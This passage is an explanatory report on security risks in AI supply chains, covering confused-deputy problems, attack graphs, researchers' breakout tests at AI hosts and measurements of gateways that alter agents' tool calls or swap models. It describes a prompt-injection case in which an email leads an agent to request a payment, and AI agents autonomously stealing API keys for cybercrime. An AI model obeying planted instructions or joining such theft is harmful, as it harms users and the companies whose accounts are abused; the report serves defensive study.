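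These results apply to very simple rules that never change. In *Computational issues in secure interoperation* (1996), the journal version of their work, Gong and Qian report that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no program could solve every case. But if each system's roles are ranked in a single order and the proposed links contain no loop by themselves, a computer can quickly find the arrangement that allows the most access. The integrator and host meet both conditions, but a company with finance and engineering teams of which neither ranks above the other fails the first.

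The arrangement of the connections also matters. If every link between companies is safe, the whole network is safe when it is tree-shaped, such as when every company connects only to one central company. It can be unsafe if the connections form a ring. Suppose the integrator's contractors may act as a gateway's support staff, the gateway's support staff may act as the host's viewers, and the host's viewers may act as the integrator's engineers. Each pair of companies would find its arrangement safe because it has only one link between them. Yet a contractor can use the three links in turn to act as one of the integrator's engineers.

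Connections between AI services can easily form rings. For example, a software firm might reach a model through a gateway and also rent servers from the cloud host that the gateway uses. Routing everything through one central company would make the rules easier to check, but a failure at that shared vendor could reach every customer at once.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its own permissions without any loop between companies. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case, based on events in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory,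 and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

Hardy found it hard to say which part of the program was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until someone gave the compiler extra permission for a different purpose. Making the compiler reject the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both its user and its own installation, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

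*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions. A user lacks a permission, another party (the deputy) has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. This can happen at an integrator that serves many customers with a single provider key. Suppose a software firm stores the claims files of sixty insurers with one model provider under the firm's key. An employee of one insurer sends a request that refers to another insurer's file. If the firm's code doesn't check who owns the file, it forwards the request with its key and the provider returns the file. This meets all four conditions without anyone stealing the key.

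The provider could not have prevented this, because as far as it could tell, a customer had asked for its own file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in longer chains, where the last service can confirm who is calling it but not whether the request goes beyond what the original user authorised. A separate key for each insurer, limited to that insurer's files, would let the provider refuse such requests.

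Language models make the problem worse because a request can be hidden in material that the model reads. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not tell it that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and has no basis for rejecting the payment. Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules, but a model's response to such text is partly random, so passing a test once does not show that the model will always refuse.

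People already plant instructions of this kind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an assessment that documented 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

### Attack graphs

Security teams use attack graphs to look for such paths in real systems. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, defines an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths that end with an intruder achieving a goal. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (2025) uses a model in which each node (a point in the graph) is a possible state of the network, such as "the intruder controls the web server". Each edge (an arrow between nodes) is the use of one or more flaws to move between states. To build the graph,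 the software needs a list of everything on the network and its flaws, with the conditions each flaw requires and what exploiting it makes possible.

A simpler version of the graph has accounts and machines as its nodes. One view in *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) includes only edges that represent logins, access rights and trust between separately run networks. This version suits AI supply chains better because an intruder with a valid key may not need a software flaw.

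To find the blast radius of a node, the analyst starts there and follows every edge until no new nodes appear. Suppose a contractor's laptop at the software firm can change a code repository, and the repository controls the system that builds the firm's software. The build system can read the database that holds the model keys of sixty insurers. It also publishes a package that fifteen other firms install automatically. The laptop's blast radius is the repository, the build system, the database, sixty accounts and fifteen firms, or 78 nodes in all. If the firm stops the build system from reading the database, the number falls to 17. The count is only a rough measure of harm, because limiting each insurer's key to a single model would reduce what an intruder could do with each account but leave the count at 78.

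Drawing these graphs by hand is impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, according to *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. The paper introduced an automatic method and tried it on a small example network. Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of fixes that would protect the network is equivalent to minimum hitting set, a well-known hard problem that involves picking the fewest items that include at least one from every group. They offer a faster method that may choose more fixes than necessary, though there is a proven limit on how many more.

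An analyst without a list of flaws can still look for risky combinations of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) scores pairs of actions by how far apart their resources are in a company's structure. The score is F × 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources and F is a weight from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Two resources in different divisions have only the whole company in common, so D is 0 and the score is between 0.5 and 1. For two teams within one division, D is 1 and the score is between 0.125 and 0.25.

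Parisel then draws an edge from one AI agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can exchange messages. The highest score among their relevant actions must also reach a threshold the company sets. An edge can reveal, for example, that an agent without access to payroll can influence one that has it. But the weights are chosen rather than measured, and Parisel warns that an edge does not prove that one agent could actually control the other. An edge in an attack graph has a firmer basis, because it depends on specific conditions that an intruder would have to meet. Parisel's method also assumes a single company structure, so to apply it to an integrator and its host, someone would have to decide where each belongs in a shared structure.

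All these methods work best when someone can see the whole network, but usually nobody in an AI supply chain can. In the three-company ring, the integrator knows that its contractors can enter the gateway and that the host's viewers can enter the integrator's system. It may not know about the link between the gateway and the host that connects these two routes. A graph with a missing edge can understate the blast radius but never overstate it.

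The companies could pool their graphs, but a complete map of who can reach what would be valuable to an intruder. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, partly avoids this problem by letting the companies calculate something about the combined graph without showing one another their parts. However, in *GRAND*, Azogagh, Birba and colleagues (2024) show that the result itself can reveal the graph. They could reconstruct the connections from the number of neighbours that each pair of nodes has in common. A joint check that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" would reveal much less, but the companies would not learn which link to remove.

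### Rules about time, labels and quantities

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes between limiting the permissions of each part of a system and controlling where information goes afterwards. Many of the rules companies rely on are of the second kind. Gong and Qian's requirement that whatever is forbidden must stay forbidden makes sense for both, but following a chain of permissions checks only rules of the first kind.

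Retention periods can add up. Suppose three companies each delete a customer's text 30 days after receiving it, and each passes a copy to the next on the last day. Every company follows its own rule, yet the text survives for 90 days. Encryption can fail in a similar way. An integrator might keep encrypted prompts for a year and destroy the keys after a day, while the service that stores its keys keeps backups for 90 days. Neither the encrypted prompts nor the keys reveal any text on their own, but an intruder who reaches both companies could read 90 days of prompts.

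Once data has reached another company, the sender can't take it back. Reid and colleagues note that data can also arrive without the conditions that applied to it, such as a customer's consent or a promise of confidentiality.

Labels cause trouble when companies interpret them differently. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field marked "authorised", which can mean one thing to the sender and another to the recipient even if both use the same format. If an integrator assumes that its host encrypts every stored password, but the host hides only those customers have marked as sensitive, unmarked passwords remain readable. Labels like this affected which secrets were exposed in a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company.

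Alerts set separately for each company can miss a pattern that shows up only across companies. Suppose each of the sixty insurers gets a warning when its model spending exceeds $500 in a day. A thief with all sixty keys who spent $400 a day on each would run up $24,000 a day without setting off a warning. Only a company that could see all the accounts, such as the software firm or the provider, could notice the total. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap and recommend that organisations share incident reports and combine their monitoring data.

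Better access rules alone cannot close these gaps. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor ignores the content and quantity of what an AI agent sends, it cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can observe. For example, checking that a claims assistant is allowed to email customers will not stop it from including someone else's medical details in an email.

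### When a single key is enough

If one stolen key gives access to everything, an intruder may not need to exploit a loop between companies. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists stolen tokens and agents with broader authority than their tasks require among the main threats to systems of AI agents, but does not count how often they cause breaches. Verizon's figure for breaches that involve a third party does not show how often one key is enough either, because it does not record how many permissions each attacker had to combine.

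Gong and Qian's definition supports the objection. A single link between two systems always passes their test, because no path leads back. A key that gave a gateway's lowest-ranked employee full control of a customer's model account would therefore count as safe, unless the companies had explicitly prohibited that access. In the 1994 model, such a prohibition covers only direct access, so the employee might still get in through a third company. Gong and Qian note that their check would work just as well if the prohibition covered indirect routes too, but the companies would still have to think to include the prohibition.

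The objection also applies to the two-link example. Link 2 lets the host's least trusted staff act as the integrator's engineers, which a careful integrator would refuse without drawing a graph. More generally, the model implies that a company can protect its internal access rules without knowing about other companies' links. It only has to admit outsiders through roles that all its own staff can already use. Anyone who left its system and came back would then gain no new access. In the example, the integrator would admit outsiders only as contractors, and the host would admit them only as viewers. The drawback is that contractors could no longer restart a model at night.

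However, it is often hard to tell how powerful a key is. The contractor's laptop in the attack graph had no direct access to any insurer's account. It could change one repository, which is an ordinary permission for a programmer, and the danger came from what could be reached three steps further on. Following the edges from each key reveals this, and is the easiest of these calculations. The hard problem of finding the largest safe set matters only to companies that want to keep as many links as possible. Even a company that finds a dangerous path may have little reason to pay to close it if its customers would bear the losses.

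## Researchers' tests of AI hosting platforms and model catalogues

Outside security researchers have tested AI companies' systems and found several ways a breach could spread from one company to another. They open ordinary accounts at a host, see how much they can access beyond what the accounts should allow, and tell the host before they publish.

### When a model's name changes hands

Hugging Face identifies each model by its author's account name followed by the model's name, and programs use this pair of names to fetch the model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an account name becomes available again when its owner deletes the account. Anyone can then register it and upload a model with the same name as the old one, and every program that still uses the old pair of names will download the new account holder's files.

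If an author deletes an account, its models disappear and programs that use them fail, so users may notice that something is wrong. They get no such warning if the author first transferred the models to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. In Unit 42's example, a dental company buys a smaller one, moves the smaller company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Clinics that use the old name notice nothing. If a stranger later registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops working and the clinics get the stranger's model without any interruption.

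Google and Microsoft run catalogues from which cloud customers can deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. In each catalogue, Unit 42 found models whose authors' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. For each test, it registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model containing code that would give it remote access. On Google's Vertex AI, Unit 42 gained access to the container running the model, but the container had only limited access within Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, it gained the deployed model's permissions, which could give an intruder a foothold in a customer's Azure environment. Unit 42 removed the code after each test.

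The policies left a gap because Hugging Face let a new owner take over a name, while the catalogues treated the name as lasting proof of where a model came from. The green tick that Google put beside some of the abandoned models meant only that Google had verified they could run on Vertex AI. A customer could have picked a stranger's model from a trusted company's catalogue without visiting Hugging Face.

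Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Someone could still register a missing author's name between scans, and the next scan might not detect the change of owner. Unit 42 mentions no similar change by Microsoft in its account of the Azure test. It also found reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and in thousands of open-source code repositories.

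Unless publishers sign their model files, a customer's simplest protection is to request an exact version by its fingerprint. A stranger's files would have a different fingerprint, so the request would fail. Customers can also keep their own copy of a model they have checked.

### Customers who share a host

An AI host has to run other people's code, because many model files contain code and training a model requires running it. Hosts usually put each customer's code in a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and limits what it can see of the machine. But containers on one machine share an operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape its container. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had tested three hosts and got past the separation between customers at all three.

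Wiz ran a specially made model on the Hugging Face service that answers users' requests, and found that such a model could have gained extra privileges and reached other customers' models. A malicious app could also have taken over the system that built everyone's apps, which would have let an attacker tamper with other customers' software. Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'* describes this second problem as access to a shared store of container images, the files used to start containers.

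The model was stored as a pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. In response, Hugging Face defended its continued support for pickles and called the move to other formats a shared responsibility. Wiz believed that many other AI hosts would have the same trouble separating customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*. By then, Wiz had reported flaws to two of them.

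The security company Wiz tested Replicate, an inference provider. Each model there ran beside a trusted helper program that passed it requests. The two programs had separate containers but shared a network connection, and the helper's messages to the rest of Replicate were unencrypted, so a malicious model could intercept them and obtain the helper's credentials. Through these messages, Wiz found a queue of requests that probably served several customers, according to its *The risk in malicious AI models*. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker could have queried customers' private models and intercepted prompts.

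Three Replicate employees, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024), explained in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that the company had known it needed to encrypt these messages, but thought the separation between containers gave it more time. It had missed the shared connection. Replicate removed the relevant network privileges from models on 2 February 2024, just over two weeks after Wiz's first report, and had encrypted the messages by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had known of or used the flaw.

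The test of SAP AI Core, where SAP's business customers train and run models, reached furthest beyond the host. Wiz's *SAPwned* reports that the researchers started with a basic customer account and an ordinary training job. After getting around a network filter that blocked the job from SAP's internal systems, they found several internal services that required no password. Some held customers' code and training data, with a folder for each customer. Another gave the researchers control of the whole cluster, the group of machines that ran SAP AI Core.

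From there they could read the keys that customers had stored with SAP so that AI Core could fetch their data from AWS, Azure and SAP's own databases. Wiz tried this with the keys in its own account and could read all of them. A real intruder could have used the held-credential route, taking other customers' keys from SAP and entering those customers' accounts at AWS or Azure, even though the flaw was in SAP's platform and not in AWS or Azure.

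SAP took nearly four months to fix the flaws. Wiz reported them on 25 January 2024, and SAP issued its first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had got around the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all of the flaws by 15 May. Wiz says the attack would have been a minor incident if SAP's internal services had themselves been better protected.

### One component beneath many hosts

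SAP and Replicate could each repair their own systems, but when a flaw is in software that many hosts use, each host has to install the repair. One example is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects customers' containers to the NVIDIA chips on which most AI services run. To do this, it needs high privileges on the machine outside the container.

In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) tested one flaw in the toolkit at two hosts. At Replicate, they got out of their container, found a password on the machine running it and reached the central request queue for a second time, by a different route. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the machine held credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, and these credentials gave access to customers' models, source code and stored secrets. How far an attacker could get with the flaw therefore depended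 on what each host had left within reach of a single machine. NVIDIA has repaired the flaw.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes another flaw in the toolkit, made public in July 2025, that let a malicious container take full control of its host machine. Wiz warned that an attacker could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July, about two months after Wiz demonstrated the flaw at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin.

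Wiz estimated that the 2025 flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News (2025). Many of the affected companies may never run a stranger's container, so this figure is a poor measure of how many customers were in danger from one another. The risk is greatest at hosts where customers run their own containers on shared machines. Wiz published proof only that the flaw gives control of a host machine, and did not name any service where its researchers went further. The warning about other customers' data is still reasonable, given what the earlier flaw exposed at Replicate and DigitalOcean.

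In the flaw's official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none". But CISA made that assessment on 18 July, only three days after NVIDIA's announcement.

Wiz advises hosts never to rely on containers alone to keep customers apart. A virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system, is a stronger barrier.

### Google's managed AI agents

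Managed AI services were running in 81% of the cloud environments Wiz observed in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026). Two tests published in 2026 examined one such service, Vertex AI, which also hosts customers' AI agents. In both, researchers exploited accounts that Google creates so that its services can act inside a customer's project. These accounts often have broad permissions by default.

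In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber found two ways for a person with few permissions to use those of a Google-managed account. First, someone with permission to update an AI agent could add code to it and then read users' chats, the agent's stored memories and files in the project. Second, in a feature for large computing jobs, Google's website gave people with a read-only role full control of a machine. That machine had access to another Google-managed account, which could read and change stored data.

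Both are confused deputy problems. A contractor with a read-only login, or someone who had stolen that login, could exploit them, but an unrelated Google customer could not. Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a test that crossed the boundary between customer and host. The researchers deployed an AI agent that revealed the credentials of its Google-managed account. With these credentials, they could read all the stored files in the customer's project and access private software images at Google, including the core of the service that runs the agents. An attacker could study the images to look for further flaws.

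Other restrictions limited what the account could do. Unit 42 found the name of a restricted storage area at Google but could not open it. Google also confirmed that the account could not alter the images that other customers' agents run from. Such access would have been a much more serious problem. The credentials in principle covered Gmail and Google Drive, but Google does not by default grant the further permission an agent would need to use them.

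Google has since changed the process for deploying agents and rewritten its documentation. It also advises customers to replace the default account with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. This advice helps only customers who know about the default account and replace it.

### What the published tests leave out

A successful test proves that an attack route existed on the day of the test. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, it would show that q, the chance that a breach at one company spreads to another, was above zero, but it would not show how large q was. The tests also cannot show how often attackers use such routes. A host that finds no sign of an attack can base that finding only on the records it kept.

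Researchers have little reason to publish a test that finds nothing, so readers can't tell from the published cases what proportion of hosts keep their customers well separated from one another. Rewards also influence what researchers examine. HackMag's *Critical Vulnerability in Nvidia Container Toolkit* (2025) reports that Wiz's team won $30,000 for its work on the 2025 flaw.

The companies behind these tests also sell protection against what they find. Hugging Face adopted Wiz's scanning products after the 2024 test, according to CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*. Unit 42 follows its findings with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Wiz now belongs to Google, which competes with other hosts that Wiz might test. Replicate, SAP and NVIDIA all acknowledged and repaired the flaws, so these commercial interests are a better reason to doubt the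 adjectives in the companies' reports, and estimates such as the 37%, than the technical findings.

Some records also blur the difference between a test and an attack. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists Unit 42's second study under the title *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), although it was the researchers who exploited the agents. Anyone counting attacks by title would include it.

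Posts by developers also suggest which problems are common. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues used an automatic classifier to pick out 312,868 security-related posts from about 2.2 million discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. In the 753 posts they studied closely, conflicts between software packages and unsafe loading of files were among the most frequent problems. But these posts are selective too, because a developer can see that a file is unsafe to load but may never learn that another customer on a shared machine has read her data.

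### From a flagged model to an exposed program

For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for models that had been flagged in automatic scans by Protect AI, a security company. They then looked for software packages from the matching repositories. They also used Hugging Face's records to find other models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, as well as apps on its site that mentioned the flagged models. The percentages in the table are shares of all 16,977 flagged models.

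| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Models that others had fine-tuned | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

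Most of the packages are container images, so a company that installs one may receive code that refers to a flagged model it did not choose. This can happen even if no attacker has compromised the package.

Warnings spread less easily than models. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from one popular text classifier, only four had moved to SafeTensors, a safer file format. The scanner had not checked most of the 24.

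Many of the 21,313 occurrences are probably harmless. The most common model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. To see which references might matter, Nguyen and colleagues examined how the Python files in their sample, which excluded tests, loaded the models. They found 553 places where the code had no safeguard and would load a flagged model in a way that could expose the program to that model's particular fault. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard against code hidden in the file. In another 261, the developer had omitted or disabled an available safeguard. The other 20 involved faults that take effect when the model runs.

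Nguyen and colleagues read the code without running it, because running untrusted programs on that scale would have been expensive and dangerous, so they did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of these 553 places. An attack could succeed only if someone ran the program, the model file contained harmful code, and the machine held or could reach something worth stealing. The scanner may also have flagged some models wrongly. But the search could not cover private code or programs that assemble a model's name as they run, so the true number of references is probably higher.

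## Resellers and gateways: what measurements show

Wiz and Unit 42 had to find a flaw before they could read other customers' data at a host, but the operator of a gateway or resale service doesn't need one, because customers' text passes through the service in readable form. Encryption doesn't prevent this because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the service ends the customer's encrypted connection at its own computers and opens a second one to the model's provider.

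The operator can keep a copy of that text, including any passwords in it. It can also send the request to a cheaper model and return the answer under the expensive model's name, drop the early part of a long conversation to save money, or charge for more tokens than the model used.

AI agents give the operator more power. An agent queries a model for its next step and runs the commands, known as tool calls, that come back. If the operator changes a command on the way, the agent runs the changed version. A coding agent often has the same permissions as the programmer who started it, so an altered command could access anything the programmer can.

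Customers can detect little of this. Copying leaves no trace in the answer. Model providers could sign their tool calls so that the agent's software could detect changes, but *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post about a study of such services, reports that the researchers found no major provider that does. Resellers also buy from one another. In an example the post takes from the study, a programmer's requests pass through four companies that can each read and change them, though she chose only the first.

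### Authorised, grey-market and criminal resellers

An authorised reseller sells access with the developer's permission. A grey-market reseller may pay for its accounts but sells access in ways the developer's terms forbid, for example to people in countries the developer does not serve. A criminal reseller uses stolen keys. Buyers often can't tell which kind they are buying from, and one seller may mix paid and stolen accounts.

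*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes some visible differences between documented sales channels and "shadow APIs". Documented channels say which service they pass requests to, belong to a company that buyers can identify, and operate only where the developer allows. The paper defines shadow APIs as services that resell access through their own accounts, get around regional limits and do not say where requests go. It found 17 of them. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished.

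These services have many users. Zhang and colleagues found the services' addresses in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 relied on at least one shadow API.

Much less is known about authorised resellers. Zhang and colleagues excluded documented channels from their tests, and the other studies below either concentrated on cheap public marketplaces or left the services unnamed without indicating which had permission. These results therefore can't show how often authorised resellers misbehave.

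### Altered commands and stolen passwords

In the largest of these studies, *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid gateways from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each gateway in a sealed environment and watched what happened when it executed every command that came back. They counted a command as maliciously altered only if the gateway had replaced it, or the software it installed, with something an attacker controlled. They also sent decoy passwords for Amazon's cloud through the gateways and checked whether anyone later used them.

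| What the gateway did | Paid (28) | Free (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered a command maliciously | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Hid the alteration until certain conditions held | 0 | 2 |
| Saw a decoy AWS password that someone then used | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The sample of paid gateways is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer. One of the 28 was bad, so the true share among similar services could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. Even if paid gateways misused passwords as often as free ones, there would be about a 30% chance that a sample of 28 included none that did.

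The two gateways that hid their behaviour would have passed a short test. One made no changes during the first 50 requests. The other acted only when an agent was running commands without asking its user, and only on projects in one of two programming languages. Other gateways may have had triggers that the researchers' tests never met, so the figures in the table are minimums.

In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent ordinary requests for code and setup instructions to 20 resellers and found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers. They calculate that the true rate of detectable additions is probably below 0.09%, but this is a rate per answer, not per reseller, and most of Liu and colleagues' gateways were harmless too. If 2.1% of resellers altered commands, as in the earlier sample, a sample of 20 would have about a 65% chance of including none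 that did. Wu and colleagues also chose resellers that took credit cards or PayPal and had English websites. The test requests were short and contained no passwords, which gave a dishonest operator little to steal.

The tests did find a smaller problem, which was that four resellers returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them. All 30 calls named a dummy tool that did nothing, and 24 of them came from one reseller. A second round of tests 11 to 18 days later produced none. A software bug could explain the calls as easily as tampering could, but an agent that relied on the reseller to enforce the ban might have run them.

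### Honest gateways in a dishonest chain

An honest gateway operator can still expose its customers if its supplier is dishonest. To study how this happens, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in online groups that gateway operators used. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. The researchers could also see into more than seven working sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the owner of a key's account can see some of the traffic sent with that key.

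They also set up badly protected gateways as decoys. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 internet addresses, and other people's services then began sending real traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 passwords and keys in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user first, so a malicious operator of a gateway the user had probably never heard of could have taken control of the work by changing one command.

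Many resellers also run the same software. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they studied were built on One API, a free program for managing and reselling access, or on its derivatives. One packaged form of New API, a derivative, has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A flaw in this shared software could expose keys and prompts at many resellers at once.

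### Whether customers get the model they pay for

When a reseller substitutes another model, the customer's text may also go to a company the customer never approved. The insurer in the earlier example might have checked one developer's rules on keeping data, but its claims could go to another developer with different rules.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 services, requesting eight models from each, for 24 combinations. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with profiles of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one requested. For example, requests for GPT-5 at two services produced answers closest to those of a small open model from the GLM family.

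Saving money is an obvious motive for some of the mismatches, but not for the four of 11 in which the closest match was a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. In those four, a careless operator might have sent requests to whichever account had capacity, or the fingerprint might not distinguish between models from the same family.

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good answers either. All three services appeared to supply Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked for it. On a set of medical exam questions, the model was 84% accurate through Google's own service but only about 37% accurate through each of the three. The scores may be so similar because the services shared a supplier or a setting, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

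Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. They trained a classifier for each model on features such as the correctness of its answers and the length of its reasoning steps. They sent each gateway 55 questions five times and counted how many of the 275 answers the classifier attributed to the advertised model. For GPT-5, the share was 97% through OpenAI's own service, 89% or more at five of the nine gateways that offered the model, and between 13% and 71% at the other four.

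Most of the gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 63% more and another 8% more. Four gateways charged between $6.53 and $11.09 for a test that cost $2.27 through OpenAI.

Wu and colleagues tested whether price predicts quality. They requested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 resellers, and asked 25 questions per model that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper ones often missed. Answers differed significantly from the official service's at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers also chose the resellers by availability rather than at random, so the result is only weak evidence that discounts mean worse service.

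Quality also changed over time. In the second round, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model gained or lost a warning flag. One reseller's Astra service, which had passed earlier, now sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and other times answered the same question correctly. A customer would see this pattern if some requests were going to an older model.

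OpenAI's service counted 36 input tokens for one question, but three resellers reported more than 4,400. The resellers could have secretly added their own instructions to the prompt or invented the extra tokens. Wu and colleagues could compare one of the three resellers' reports with the account balance, and found that it had charged for the extra tokens.

### How often the tests are wrong

To find out how reliable their tests were, Zhang and colleagues built six services, three honest and three that substituted another model. They tried LLMmap and model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Wu and colleagues instead simulated resellers by mixing real answers from Astra with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model.

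| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' questions, Luna gives a quarter of the answers | 0 of 1,000 | 96% |
| The same, Luna gives half | 0 of 1,000 | 22% |
| The same, Luna gives all | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |

With a false-alarm rate of 3%, LLMmap would flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so false alarms alone can't explain the 11 mismatches. False alarms would matter more in a market where cheating was rare. If 100 of 1,000 services substituted models, LLMmap would flag 95 of them and 27 honest services, so more than a fifth of its flags would be wrong.

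The last three rows show that a reseller could cheat with little risk, because the test almost always misses a similar but cheaper model that answers only a quarter of requests. When a much weaker model answered a quarter of requests, the test caught it in every simulation. The test would probably do worse in practice, because Wu and colleagues had picked questions that these particular substitutes got wrong.

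A flag also can't show why the answers differ. One same-price reseller was flagged only because its version of Claude refused more questions, and the flag disappeared when the researchers ignored refusals. Another appeared to add instructions meant for a coding program to each request, which could have lowered its scores even if it used the right model.

### Attacks on gateways

Gateways attract thieves because they hold keys for several model services. Pillar Security set up decoys that looked like unprotected AI systems and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Attempts began within hours after a system appeared in public search tools for internet-connected devices. Pillar connected some of the activity to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model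 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price.

By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a different group, which was looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. An intruder on such a server could reach that data as well as the model. But decoys only record attempts, and many of these would fail against a system with a working password.

Amazon's decoys later detected thieves who had automated the theft and use of API keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that, starting on 3 October 2026, AI agents searched for exposed gateways and AI apps, took their keys, tested them and added them to a shared pool. The stolen keys then paid for the models that ran the agents. Some agents sent the decoys requests containing the agents' own records, which named hundreds of targets. Amazon said that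 it disrupted the campaign on 5 November and that the thieves had not necessarily breached every target on the list.

### The trade in stolen access

In LLMjacking, the people who steal access to AI models are often not the ones who sell it. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, its incident-response business, described one group of criminals who break into companies and another who run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that one such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google inferred from the price that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. Someone supplying this service used one victim's access to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours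 and ran up a bill of nearly $1 million.

That is more than 17 calls a second, at nearly $2 each. The service would have to sell about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn what this one victim was charged. Sellers can offer such low prices because they don't pay for what their customers use.

In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders switched on the AI model service in accounts where the victim had not been using it, so a company could receive a bill for model access it had never bought.

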